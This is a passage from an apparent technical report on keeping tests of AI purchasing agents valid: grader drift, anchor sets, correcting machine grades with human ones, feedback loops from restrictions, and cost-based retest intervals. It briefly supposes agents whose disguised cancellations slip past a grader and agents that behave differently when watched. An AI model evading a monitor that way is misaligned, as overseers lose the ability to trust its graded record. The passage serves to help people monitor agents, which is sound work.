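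Medical researchers routinely set the length of follow-up in advance. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, planned to check a tool for patients with chest pain by counting heart attacks within 30 days of each patient's arrival. This gives a patient who arrived last month the same follow-up period as one who arrived four years ago.

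A short follow-up gives an earlier result but leaves fewer breaches to count. Detecting a rise in the one-month breach rate from 0.5% to 1.0% takes about 4,700 agreements per period, compared with 1,140 if the company waits the full four months. A company with many agreements can use the one-month figure as an early warning and confirm it later, but one with few will probably have to wait for the four-month figure.

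The company could also divide June's 1.0% by the quarter of breaches it expects to have seen, which gives the correct 4%. Both methods assume that breaches come to light as quickly as before. If the company gives suppliers an easier complaint form, the one-month figure will rise even though the agent hasn't changed. Once the older agreements have had their full four months, the company can check what share of their breaches came to light in the first month.

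### How a change of grader looks like a change in the agent

To avoid paying for human audits, the company could have a language model read the correspondence for every agreement and flag the broken ones. Dobi and colleagues give the rate that such a grader will report:

reported rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here r is the share of real breaches that the grader catches, and f is the share of kept agreements that it wrongly flags. With a true rate of 2%, r at 90% and f at 1%, the grader reports 2.8%. If its replacement has an f of 3%, the reported rate rises to 4.7%, and the company may think its agent has become much worse. With f still at 1%, a fall in r from 90% to 70% would lower the reported rate only to 2.4%. When breaches are rare, wrongly flagged agreements affect the reported rate much more than missed breaches do, because there are many more kept agreements than breaches.

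One might expect newer graders to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by having old and new versions of three open-weight models grade the same machine learning research proposals, and found no consistent direction:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.
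- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific rationale for each.

Each result needs a different response. A company can adjust for a uniform shift like Qwen's, at least on average. No single adjustment can correct Gemma's shift, because the order of the proposals changed. The company would have to regrade old cases or keep the old grader. The new Mistral version was useless for grading these proposals, though it could still tell better from worse in a set of code reviews. Companies can't count on a newer version being stricter, though three pairs of models are too few to show what is typical.

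A grader can also start making errors without being updated, if agents begin producing output that it handles badly. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared safety benchmarks and found that scorers disagreed most on borderline responses, such as refusals that go on to explain the harmful topic. They suggest that graders may become less reliable as models give more hedged and partial answers, though they did not follow any grader over time. For example, a purchasing agent that used to cancel orders outright might start sending long, courteous letters that have the same effect, and a grader that has seen only blunt cancellations might count the agreements as kept.

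### Anchors and regraded transcripts

To tell whether the agent or the grader has changed, the company can keep an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of old cases that people have graded. The current grader regrades these cases at regular intervals. The agent can't alter them, so if the grader's scores move away from the human scores, the grader must have changed.

Li built a monitor on this principle, using betting to accumulate evidence, and tested it on a real grader change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new grader's average scores were up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five new cases, the monitor detected the change in all 60 simulated streams of assistant answers. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 cases, it detected the change in only 7% of streams. For streams of summaries, the larger setup detected the change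 in 83%.

With too few anchors, a monitor can mistake a change in the grader for a change in the agent, which can be worse than missing an alarm. When Li simulated a much harsher grader, the smaller setup made this mistake in 48 of 60 streams, because evidence of falling scores built up before the anchors could show that the grader had changed. The larger setup never made it on the same data. The anchors have to reveal a change of grader before the main monitor raises an alarm, so a company that grades more of its agreements must also regrade anchors more often.

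Anchors also have to resemble current cases. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma had become stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, but by only 0.11 on a broader pool. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors understated the shift, giving 0.45 compared with 0.73 on the pool. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grader calls before any replacement, which should be enough to distinguish a shift from a reordering or a collapse. However, these results suggest that the audit is a poor guide to the size of a shift.

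Regrading old transcripts with a new grader, as recommended earlier, can't always show whether the agent has changed. Suppose the old grader gave a rate of 2.8% for March and the new one gives 4.7% for June. If the new grader also gives 4.7% for March, there is no sign that the agent has changed. If it gives 2.8% for March, either the agent has become worse or the new grader makes more mistakes on June's transcripts. Regrading and the anchors can't distinguish between these explanations because both use only old output, so people have to grade some of June's cases.

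### Correcting many machine grades with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* combines machine grades for many cases with human grades for a random few. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest version:

corrected rate = machine rate on the many − (machine rate on the few − human rate on the few)

The part in parentheses is the grader's average error, which the company can measure because the few have both kinds of grade.

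Suppose an AI grader reads 10,000 agreements and flags 2.3% of them. The grader and people both check another 1,000, chosen at random. The people find 21 breaches. The grader catches 19 of these and wrongly flags three kept agreements, which makes 22 flags. Its average error is 2.2% − 2.1% = 0.1 points, so the corrected rate is 2.3% − 0.1% = 2.2%. The table compares this with an overly suspicious grader and with using no AI grader.

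| Grader | Flagged among 10,000 | Wrong flags in the 1,000 | Missed breaches in the 1,000 | Estimated breach rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.3% | 3 | 2 | 2.2% | 0.27 points |
| Suspicious | 4.0% | 21 | 3 | 2.2% | 0.52 points |
| None (people only) | – | – | – | 2.1% | 0.45 points |

With the accurate grader, 1,000 human grades give an estimate about as precise as 2,800 would alone. The correction also removes the suspicious grader's bias, but the resulting estimate is less precise than one from the human grades alone. This happens roughly when the grader and the people disagree more often than the AI breaks agreements, which is a real risk when the behavior is rare.

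A refinement avoids the problem by weighting the machine grades according to how closely they track the human ones. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. With the best weight, about 0.4 here, even the suspicious grader would reduce the standard error to about 0.37 points.

A biased grader can still be useful. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the invented example of a grader that rewards long answers and so marks down a change that makes text shorter. The paper's method can correct for that bias if people grade a random sample well. The sample also has to come from the period being measured. If the company measures the grader's error in March and subtracts it in June, it assumes without checking that the grader makes the same mistakes on June's cases.

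*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that runs such checks every week. People grade about 300 items, with extra weight on newer ones, and the AI grader passes if it differs from them no more than they differ from one another. The grader passed every week during a large online trial, but the reviewers still found kinds of failure that the agreement scores would have missed, including gaps in the grading rules.

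Nobody in these studies graded negotiations, and a human grade of a negotiation may also be wrong. For example, someone who reads only the agent's messages can't tell that a delivery failed to arrive a month later. Standards can also change, and Li notes that a company then has to refresh its anchors. For broken agreements, the human grade should come from a full audit after the due date, which means the correction doesn't remove the delay.

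### Outcomes that the score itself has changed

The company uses its scores to decide which agents to restrict, and the restrictions change the outcomes it would use to check those scores. Hospitals have the same problem with models that predict which patients will get worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids and the blood pressure holds, so the warning looks like a false alarm, and the model looks worse the better the treatment works.

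Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how large this effect could be. When the model's warnings raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of warnings followed by a bad outcome was about 65% too low in relative terms, even though the model's true accuracy never changed.

In the running example, configurations that score near 60% break 7% of their agreements. Suppose supervisors start blocking these configurations' bad orders and prevent five of every seven breaches. The observed rate falls to 2%, the same as for approved configurations, and the test no longer seems to predict breaches. If the company then drops the test and the supervision, the rate will return to 7%.

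A restriction imposed because of a bad score can also cause the failures that the score predicted. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that denies a form of life support to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10%. Those patients then die more often, which seems to confirm the prediction. For an agent, the restriction might be that a manager must approve every message. If the manager is slow, the agent misses deadlines and breaks agreements it would otherwise have kept. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that a model can cause harm while its accuracy holds steady, and that falling accuracy may be a sign of benefit.

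The cheapest remedy is to record every intervention and monitor only the cases that nobody touched. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can work if the analyst compares cases with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds:

- Among cases with the same score and other recorded facts, the decision to intervene has nothing to do with what would have happened otherwise.
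- The untouched cases differ from the rest, but by the same amount throughout.

Competent supervisors will violate the first condition, because they step in when an order looks suspicious. The second may hold for a while, but it would fail if the company gave supervisors a better dashboard. They would then catch more bad orders, and the orders they left alone would look safer than before. The method also runs out of data as people come to trust the score. If supervisors step in on nearly every order from a low-scoring agent, hardly any untouched orders remain, which Feng and colleagues warn can delay detection.

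A supervisor who blocks an agent's order can see what the agent was trying to do, so the company can count attempted breaches as well as completed ones. Doctors can't do the same with patients, because they never see the collapse that treatment prevented. The count is imperfect, since the agent might have corrected itself without the block, or might behave differently because it knows that someone is checking.

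Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the interventions prevented and add them back. If supervisors stepped in on 10% of agreements and prevented a breach in half of those, they prevented breaches in 5% of all agreements, so the observed breach rate of 2% becomes 7%. The method recovered the true accuracy in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how effective the interventions are, and no test can confirm that the analyst has accounted for everything that influenced the interventions. It also covers only a single yes-or-no prediction per case, whereas an agent may make dozens of decisions within one agreement.

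Randomization needs fewer assumptions. The company could exempt a random sample of low-scoring agents' orders from blocking. It would need about 270 agreements in each group to tell 7% from 2%, and about 14 breaches would occur that supervisors would have prevented. In medicine, withholding warnings from random patients raises ethical objections. With small orders for office supplies, the company can limit the damage and compensate the suppliers, but nobody should run such an experiment with an agent that might do serious harm.

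Alternatively, the company can introduce the restrictions in one department after another, in random order, and compare departments that have them with departments that don't yet. The order has to be random because a company that started with its most troubled departments would be comparing them with calmer ones. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend a similar design for hospitals, which gives the model to whole units or teams chosen at random, but they note that such trials are expensive and may take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Agreements within a department also resemble each other. If their correlation is only 0.02, 1,000 agreements spread over ten departments provide about as much information as 340 independent ones.

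### Monitoring without any outcomes

When outcomes are too scarce or arrive too late, the company can still tell without audits whether test scores have fallen, more orders involve disputes or the agent's messages have changed. It can also predict the breach rate for a new mix of tasks by reweighting old results, as it did when disputes became more common. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reweighting to scores that combine human and machine grades.

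Reweighting assumes that outcomes within each type of task haven't changed, and concept drift violates that assumption. The tool update in the running example didn't change the task mix or the scores, so reweighting would still have predicted 2% when the true rate was 8%, however much data on the task mix and scores the company collected.

The company might have noticed a jump in canceled orders in the tool's logs. That would have been a good reason to investigate, but someone would still have had to check which cancellations broke an agreement, because some are legitimate.

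Alarms based on a cheap grader can similarly miss declines that the grader can't detect. Li tested ways of using a cheap grader to decide when to pay for a stronger one, on answers that had become worse in a respect the cheap grader couldn't detect. One rule used the cheap grader's scores to predict when a stronger grade would be informative, and it never requested one. Even a monitor that regularly requested stronger grades missed a mild decline in one topic when it pooled all the topics, but it could detect the decline when it tracked each topic separately. A company can use label-free alarms to direct most of its audits, but it should assign some at random, including to types of agreement where nothing seems to have changed.

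## When is revalidation worth its cost?

How often a company should revalidate its test depends on what each revalidation costs, how often the relation between scores and outcomes breaks, and how much the company loses while a break goes unnoticed. If it never revalidates, it may go on trusting an agent that has started to break agreements, but if it revalidates every week, it may spend more on auditors than it could lose to broken agreements.

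### What each side costs

Revalidation costs money for test runs and human audits, and it can delay an update if the company waits for the results before releasing it. Outdated evidence also costs money, because the company may trust an agent that is no longer reliable or keep supervising one long after an update has made it reliable.

Test runs are the easiest cost to estimate. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks for coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, 500 matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cost $920. The actual cost is probably lower, because a ten-round game takes far fewer steps than a coding task.

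Costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which draws on a later version of the same leaderboard, reports a total of about $46,000 for 242 runs of an agent through a whole benchmark, or $190 per run. But one run of a frontier model through GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The article also cites a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass through a common coding benchmark and over $2,200 for the most expensive model on a harder one. It also notes that developers may need dozens of passes while building an agent.

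Those prices mostly cover a single attempt at each task. Running every task eight times to measure the agents' consistency would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Hugging Face reports that developers can shrink sets of simple questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but can shrink agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Even that saving may not help the purchasing company, because a subset of tasks that ranks agents correctly can still give the wrong cooperation rate. *EarlyEval* saves money by predicting the outcome of a run before it finishes. This would be risky in a repeated game, where an agent that defects only in the last two rounds looks perfectly cooperative until then.

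Audits cost much more than matches. The table uses an invented cost of $200 per agreement for reading the correspondence and checking the delivery. The sample sizes come from earlier sections.

| Question | New evidence needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Has the cooperation rate fallen by ten points? | 290 matches | $530 |
| Do approved configurations now break 8% of agreements instead of 2%? | 200 audits | $40,000 |
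| Do they now break 4% instead of 2%? | 1,140 audits | $228,000 |
| Has the correlation between scores and breaches fallen from 0.5 to 0.3? | 276 configurations, with 500 matches and 100 audits each | $5.8 million |

Re-measurement is therefore almost free, and the company can do it whenever it likes, but revalidation needs a budget. Few companies could justify the cost in the last row for a single agent, so most will check whether approved agents still behave as predicted, without establishing whether the test still ranks agents correctly.

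*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of about five to ten per year. This will make matches cheaper, unless the company keeps moving to newer and more expensive models, but it won't reduce what auditors charge.

### A simple retest interval

Suppose a retest costs c, changes that break the test's validity arrive at an average rate of λ per year, and the company loses L per year for as long as such a change goes unnoticed. If the company retests every T years, it pays for 1/T retests a year. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two retests, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average and costs LT/2. With λ changes a year, the total yearly cost is about

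c/T + λLT/2

Frequent retests make the first term large and infrequent ones make the second term large. The total is lowest when its derivative with respect to T, −c/T² + λL/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c / (λL))

For the purchasing agent, take c to be the $40,000 for 200 audits. If the company makes 10,000 agreements a year, a rise in the breach rate from 2% to 8% means 600 more broken agreements. At roughly $1,700 each, L is about $1 million a year. If such a change comes once every two years, λ is 0.5 and

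T = √(80,000 / 500,000) = 0.4 years

or a little under five months. The company would spend $100,000 a year on retests and lose another $100,000 a year to changes it hasn't noticed yet. The two terms are always equal at the best interval, which gives a quick check on an existing budget. A company that spends far more on retesting than it expects to lose between retests is probably testing too often.

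The formula assumes that every retest catches the change. A sample of 200 audits was chosen to have an 80% chance of doing so. If each retest catches an existing change with probability q, the company misses it (1 − q)/q times on average, and each miss adds a whole interval. The average unnoticed time becomes T(1/q − 1/2), so

T = √(c / [λL(1/q − 1/2)])

With q = 0.8, T falls to about 0.33 years and the total yearly cost rises from $200,000 to about $245,000.

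Costs other than the audits make the best interval longer. At the 5% level, one in 20 retests of an unchanged agent raises a false alarm. If the company then suspends the agent and loses $100,000, each retest costs an extra $5,000 on average. If every retest also delays an update by two weeks, at $10,000 a week, c rises to $65,000. With perfect detection, the best interval is then 0.51 years.

A delay in outcomes can be very expensive, though it doesn't affect the best interval between retests. In the earlier example, breaches took up to four months to come to light. An auditor who waits that long leaves every unnoticed change in place four months longer, which costs 0.5 × $1 million × ⅓, or about $167,000 a year, however often the company retests. It would be worth paying a good deal for an earlier signal, such as the breaches that come to light within a month.

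The formula also assumes that changes arrive at a steady rate, that each causes its full loss at once, that nobody notices it before the next retest, and that the company then stops the loss immediately. None of these is quite true. For example, changes cluster around updates, and suppliers may complain before the next retest. The formula also slightly overcounts losses, because a relation that has already broken can't break again. Correcting for this only lengthens the interval from 0.40 to 0.43 years, but it also shows that if a retest costs more than L/λ, the company would lose less by never retesting. That limit is $2 million here, so a $40,000 retest is well worth doing, but the $5.8 million study is not.

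### If an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

Few companies will know λ or L accurately, but because of the square root, a tenfold error in either one changes the best interval by a factor of only 3.2. The table shows what happens if a company retests every 0.4 years but the true loss rate is not $1 million.

| True loss rate, per year | Best interval | Yearly cost at the best interval | Yearly cost at 0.4 years |
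|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.26 years | $63,000 | $110,000 |
| $1 million | 0.40 years | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $10 million | 0.13 years | $632,000 | $1,100,000 |

A tenfold error in either direction raises the cost by 74%, but underestimating the loss rate wastes $468,000 a year, while overestimating it wastes only $47,000. An unsure company should therefore retest more often than its middle estimate implies. Since the yearly cost rises linearly with λL for any given interval, the company should choose the interval using the average of λL over the plausible values. If $50,000, $500,000 and $5 million are equally likely, the average is $1.85 million and the best interval is 0.21 years, about half of what the middle estimate gives.

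If λ is ten times higher instead of L, the overcounting becomes more serious. The simple formula gives 46 days, and the corrected one gives about 60.

### What research on retraining adds

Machine learning researchers have studied the closely related question of when to retrain a model whose data have drifted. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) weigh the cost of retraining against a *staleness cost*, the loss from keeping a model trained on old data. The second term of the interval formula generalizes staleness cost to the expected loss from acting on evidence that no longer holds.

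They calculate it for the cases the model is about to handle:

1. Take the latest data with known answers and find the model's mistakes.
2. Weight each mistake by how similar it is to the upcoming cases, and add up the weights.
3. Do the same with the data on which the model was trained.
4. Subtract the second total from the first, after adjusting for the amount of data.

The weighting matters because some drift is harmless. In the paper's example, a real estate firm predicts house prices for customers who want mansions. If only the prices of studio apartments have changed, retraining would gain the firm little. The subtraction is for when customers start asking about harder cases but the market hasn't changed. The model then makes more mistakes, but retraining on the same kind of data would produce the same model.

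The purchasing company could adapt this by weighting its audits according to next quarter's orders. If breaches have risen only in disputes and the agent will handle only renewals, the old evidence is still good enough.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis express the cost of retraining in the same units as mistakes. For instance, an administrator might decide that five seconds of computing count the same as 150 wrong predictions. They compare rules that retrain when the staleness cost passes a threshold, when its running total passes a threshold, or at a fixed interval. Each rule uses the settings that minimized the total cost on earlier data. For comparison, they also retrain a model whenever ADWIN or the Drift Detection Method raises an alarm. The table gives averages over a range of retraining costs, for predictions of electricity prices and flight delays.

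| Rule | Electricity: retrainings | Electricity: cost above the optimum | Flights: retrainings | Flights: cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 2.4 | 0% | 25 | 0% |
| Staleness threshold | 2.4 | 8% | 28 | 6% |
| Fixed interval | 7.8 | 64% | 24 | 5% |
| ADWIN | 20 | 286% | 24 | 86% |
| Drift Detection Method | 12 | 157% | 11 | 100% |
| Never retrain | 0 | 17% | 0 | 141% |

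For electricity, following ADWIN's alarms cost nearly four times as much as the best schedule, while never retraining cost only 17% more than the best schedule. ADWIN retrained the model 18 more times than the best schedule did, and accuracy was 72% rather than 71%. For flights, ADWIN retrained about as often on average as the best schedule but still cost 86% more. The best schedule retrains less often when retraining is more expensive, whereas the frequency of ADWIN's alarms doesn't depend on that expense.

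The fixed interval that the formula for T recommends did very well for flights and poorly for electricity. A regular schedule may not be close to the best one if changes come at irregular times.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the costs over a fixed number of periods. Apart from a constant factor, their objective is

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

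Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. They tested several methods on electricity prices over eight periods, with these results:

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| Forecasting method of Regol and colleagues | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
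| Staleness threshold | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN at the 5% level | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |

When retraining was expensive, ADWIN's one retraining raised accuracy from about 66% to 70%. Over eight periods, those four points are worth 0.32, well below the 0.9 that the retraining cost. When retraining was cheap, ADWIN still triggered only one retraining, although five or six would have been best. A company can adjust a detector's sensitivity, but it can't tell from the data which setting suits a given retraining price. A drift alarm is evidence that something has changed, but the company still has to work out whether acting on it is worth the money.

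The forecasting method predicts how accurate each current and future model will be in each coming period, based on when the model was trained, when it will be used and how much the data have recently shifted. It then compares the predicted cost of retraining now with that of waiting. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and the staleness threshold was slightly better on the seventh. On the dataset where Regol and colleagues deliberately misstated α, only a large error raised the total cost by more than 1%, and overstating the cost of retraining did more harm than understating it.

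They also give an upper bound on how many retrainings the best schedule can contain:

r ≤ H − √(α/G)

H is the number of periods, and G is the most the error rate can change from using the next period's model instead of the current one. If the bound is below 1, retraining is not worthwhile. With eight periods and a G of two percentage points, that happens when α exceeds 0.98. The bound is cautious. In one simulated dataset, the best schedule stopped retraining at an α of about 0.5, but the bound ruled out retraining only above 0.96. As stated, the bound can also be one too low when retraining is cheap, because it rules out a schedule that retrains every period if retraining has any cost at all. A bound below 1 still correctly implies that retraining is never worthwhile for horizons of three periods or more.

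### What a result is worth

Unlike retraining, revalidation doesn't change the agent, so it's worth doing only if the result might change what the company does. *Value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result instead of before.

Suppose the company would gain $60,000 from using the agent for another quarter if the test still predicts breaches, and lose $60,000 if it doesn't. The company thinks there is an 80% chance that the test still predicts breaches.

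| Decision | Test still holds (80%) | Test no longer holds (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the agent | +$60,000 | −$60,000 | +$36,000 |
| Stop using it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Revalidate perfectly, then choose | +$60,000 | $0 | +$48,000 |

Without more information, the company should keep using the agent. A perfect revalidation would be worth $48,000 − $36,000 = $12,000. This is the *expected value of perfect information*, and no real study can be worth more. A $40,000 revalidation would therefore waste money for this one quarter, but not if ten departments were about to base the same decision on its result.

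Information is worth most when the company is most undecided. Perfect information is worth $30,000 if the test has a 50% chance of holding, but only $3,000 if the chance is 95%.

Real studies make mistakes. The *expected value of sample information* is what a study of a particular size is worth, given the errors it is likely to make:

(average value of the best decision after seeing the data) − (value of the best decision now)

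Suppose there is a 20% chance that a test is broken, and revalidation detects a broken test 80% of the time and wrongly flags a valid one 5% of the time. Revalidation then saves $60,000 in 16% of cases (0.2 × 0.8) and needlessly gives up $60,000 in 4% (0.8 × 0.05), so it is worth $7,200 on average.

The same study is worth nothing if the company is already 95% sure that the test holds. Even if the study flagged a problem, there would still be a 54% chance that the test holds, so the company would keep using the agent whatever the study found. A study would have to be larger to be worth running.

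For the same reason, L in the interval formula has to be the loss that the company could avoid by acting on the result, which may be much smaller than the total harm. If broken agreements cost an extra $1 million a year but replacing the agent with human buyers would cost $700,000 a year, discovering the problem saves only $300,000 a year. The best interval then grows from 0.4 to 0.73 years.

### A case from medicine

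Sadatsafavi, a health researcher at the University of British Columbia, and colleagues have worked out the value of validating a model that predicts who will die within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors would give a more aggressive treatment to patients whose predicted risk is at least 2%. The alternative is to treat everybody. A 2% threshold implies that missing one patient who will die is as bad as treating 49 patients unnecessarily, so the *net benefit* of using the model is

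(share of patients correctly treated) − (share unnecessarily treated) / 49

Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, checked the model on 500 American patients from a large trial. Its net benefit was 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everybody. To test how reliable this difference was, they resampled the patients 10,000 times. Treating everybody had the higher net benefit in 24% of the samples. For each of those, they recorded how much doctors would have gained by switching from the model to treating everybody, and they recorded zero for the rest. The average across all the samples was 0.0005, which is the expected value of perfect information.

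That is tiny for one patient, but across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, it amounts to about 400 more correctly treated patients, or 19,600 fewer unnecessary treatments. With the trial's full American sample of 23,034, the value of further information fell to zero.

Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, then asked how large the next study should be. Starting again from 500 patients in the same trial, they estimated the value of perfect information at 0.00125 and the value of a study with 1,000 more patients at 0.00101, about 80% of the possible gain. Going beyond 4,000 patients added little.

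The second estimate of the value of perfect information is two and a half times the first, probably because of a small difference in assumptions. The later paper uses a flat prior, which has the same effect as adding a few imaginary patients to the data. Only two of the 43 patients who died had a predicted risk below 2%, so adding one imaginary death to that group shrinks the model's lead over treating everybody from 0.0020 to about 0.0002 on the published counts. The choice is then almost tied, which makes more information more valuable. A company that has audited 1,000 agreements and found 20 breaches has even fewer events, so it should calculate the value of a study under several reasonable priors before relying on the result.

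The company can weigh the benefit of revalidation against its cost more easily than the hospitals can, because it can put a price on most broken agreements with suppliers. The hospitals measure net benefit in patients, so they can't compare it directly with a study's budget, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues deliberately don't propose a rule for choosing the sample size.

### Severe or irreversible harm

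All these calculations use averages, so a certain loss of $10,000 counts the same as a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Sadatsafavi and colleagues explicitly assume a risk-neutral decision-maker. A company that a single loss could bankrupt is not risk-neutral, and people who could be injured have even less reason to be.

One reply is to make the decision more cautious. Regol and colleagues compare the 95th percentile of the predicted costs instead of the median, which gave better results on five of six datasets. This helps when forecasts are noisy, but it doesn't protect against a disaster with a probability of one in 10,000, which lies far beyond the 95th percentile.

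A better reply is to limit the probability of the disaster directly. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance per year of signing a contract that ruins the company while a change goes unnoticed. With λ at 0.5, the yearly chance of ruin is 0.5 × T/2 × 1%. To keep it below one in 10,000, the company would have to retest every two weeks, at a cost of about $1 million a year. Even that would fail if the audits had to wait four months for outcomes, because the wait alone would make the yearly chance of ruin about one in 600.

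Retesting can stop a loss that builds up gradually, but it can't undo one that has already happened. If the possible harm is severe and sudden, the company should limit what the agent can do, for instance by requiring a person to sign every large contract. It can then choose a retest interval based only on the losses that remain possible.

### Unknown rates of change

A more basic objection is that nobody knows λ. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, but this is a poor substitute for λ because many of those changes may not affect behavior, and the figure excludes the company's own updates to tools and instructions.

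The company can at least use its own records to put an upper limit on λ. If it has revalidated regularly for two years and never found a broken relation, λ is below about 1.5 a year with 95% confidence, assuming that the checks would have caught a break. Using 1.5 gives an interval of about 12 weeks. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would take six years without a broken relation, and by then the company will probably have replaced the agent several times. So its records can support somewhat longer intervals over time, but they can't be used to estimate the risk from a kind of change that has never happened before, such as the first negotiations with other companies' AI agents.

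This is a good reason to treat T as approximate, but a weaker reason to abandon the calculation, because any schedule implies some assumption about λ and L. A company that revalidates once a year at a cost of $40,000 is acting as if λL were $80,000. If its managers believe a broken test would cost $1 million a year, that schedule makes sense only if they also expect a test to break about once in 12 years.

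### When somebody else bears the loss

The formula gives the interval that is best for whoever does the calculation. If suppliers bear 90% of the cost of broken agreements, the company's own L is only $100,000, and its best interval is 1.26 years instead of 0.4. Retests and its own losses then cost it about $63,000 a year, while the suppliers lose about $285,000. The total is nearly $350,000, compared with $200,000 at the shorter interval. A developer whose customers bear the consequences of a model's behavior has the same incentive to retest too rarely.

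If the company had to compensate suppliers in full, its own calculation would also give 0.4 years. But to be compensated, suppliers would have to notice the breach and prove it, which is harder for small ones. Governments can instead require outside audits. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their voluntary work with outside evaluators. However, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes many open questions about the science and the evaluators' independence.

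The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a developer might pass an outdated test every year and use the certificate as a defense when its agents cause harm. A testing requirement therefore does little for suppliers unless somebody also does the expensive work of checking that the test still predicts broken agreements.

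Cost also determines who can do the checking. Hugging Face argues that money now limits academic groups, government institutes and journalists before technical ability does, and that several of them often pay separately for nearly identical evaluations. It proposes that evaluators publish their detailed results in a shared format, and estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. Companies that use the same model could share match transcripts in this way. Sharing audits would help less, because each company gives its agent different tools and instructions, so one company's breach rate may be a poor guide to another's.

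## What should prompt a retest, and how large should it be?

A scheduled date, a known change to the configuration or its use, or a statistical alarm can each prompt a retest. Companies need all three triggers because each misses changes that the others catch. The schedule is for periods when a company has no particular reason to suspect a change. Often it does have a reason, such as a new tool or a run of bad results, and waiting for the next scheduled date would be a mistake.

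### Dates, changes and alarms

A known change is the best prompt for a retest, because the company can test before the change affects any supplier. But it is hard to know what counts as a change. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a new model version, an edited prompt template or an updated document collection can alter a product's behavior without any visible change to its code. A company that reviews only code changes would miss all of these, as well as changes that nobody announces, such as a provider altering the model behind an endpoint or the agent's memory filling up with notes about late suppliers.

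A statistical alarm can catch unannounced changes, but only in something the company monitors and after a delay. A scheduled check doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but it comes, on average, half an interval after the change and can detect changes only in what it measures. A company that reruns its matches every month but never audits an agreement could overlook concept drift for years.

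| Kind of drift | Calendar date | Known change | Statistical alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score drift | found at the next rerun of the test | found before release, if the company knows of the change | found if matches run continuously |
| Input drift | found if the check compares the mix of tasks | found when the company itself assigns new work | found from task records, without audits |
| Concept drift | found only if the check includes audits | suspected at once, but only outcomes can confirm it | found only from audited outcomes |
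| Instrument drift | found if the check includes old cases that people have graded | found when the company replaces the grader or the opponents | found if the company keeps regrading those cases |

Checking after known changes also allows scheduled retests to be less frequent. If half of the changes that break the test come with updates that the company checks immediately, scheduled retests have to detect only the other half, and the best interval from the previous section grows from 0.4 to about 0.57 years.

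The company can't afford $40,000 of audits every time somebody edits the agent's instructions. A reasonable rule is to rerun the matches after a wording change, and to audit agreements after a change that gives the agent a new way to act or a new kind of counterpart, because the old pairs of scores and outcomes include no comparable cases. Small edits can add up, so the company should compare each rerun with the results for the configuration it originally approved as well as with the previous rerun.

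### What practitioners lack

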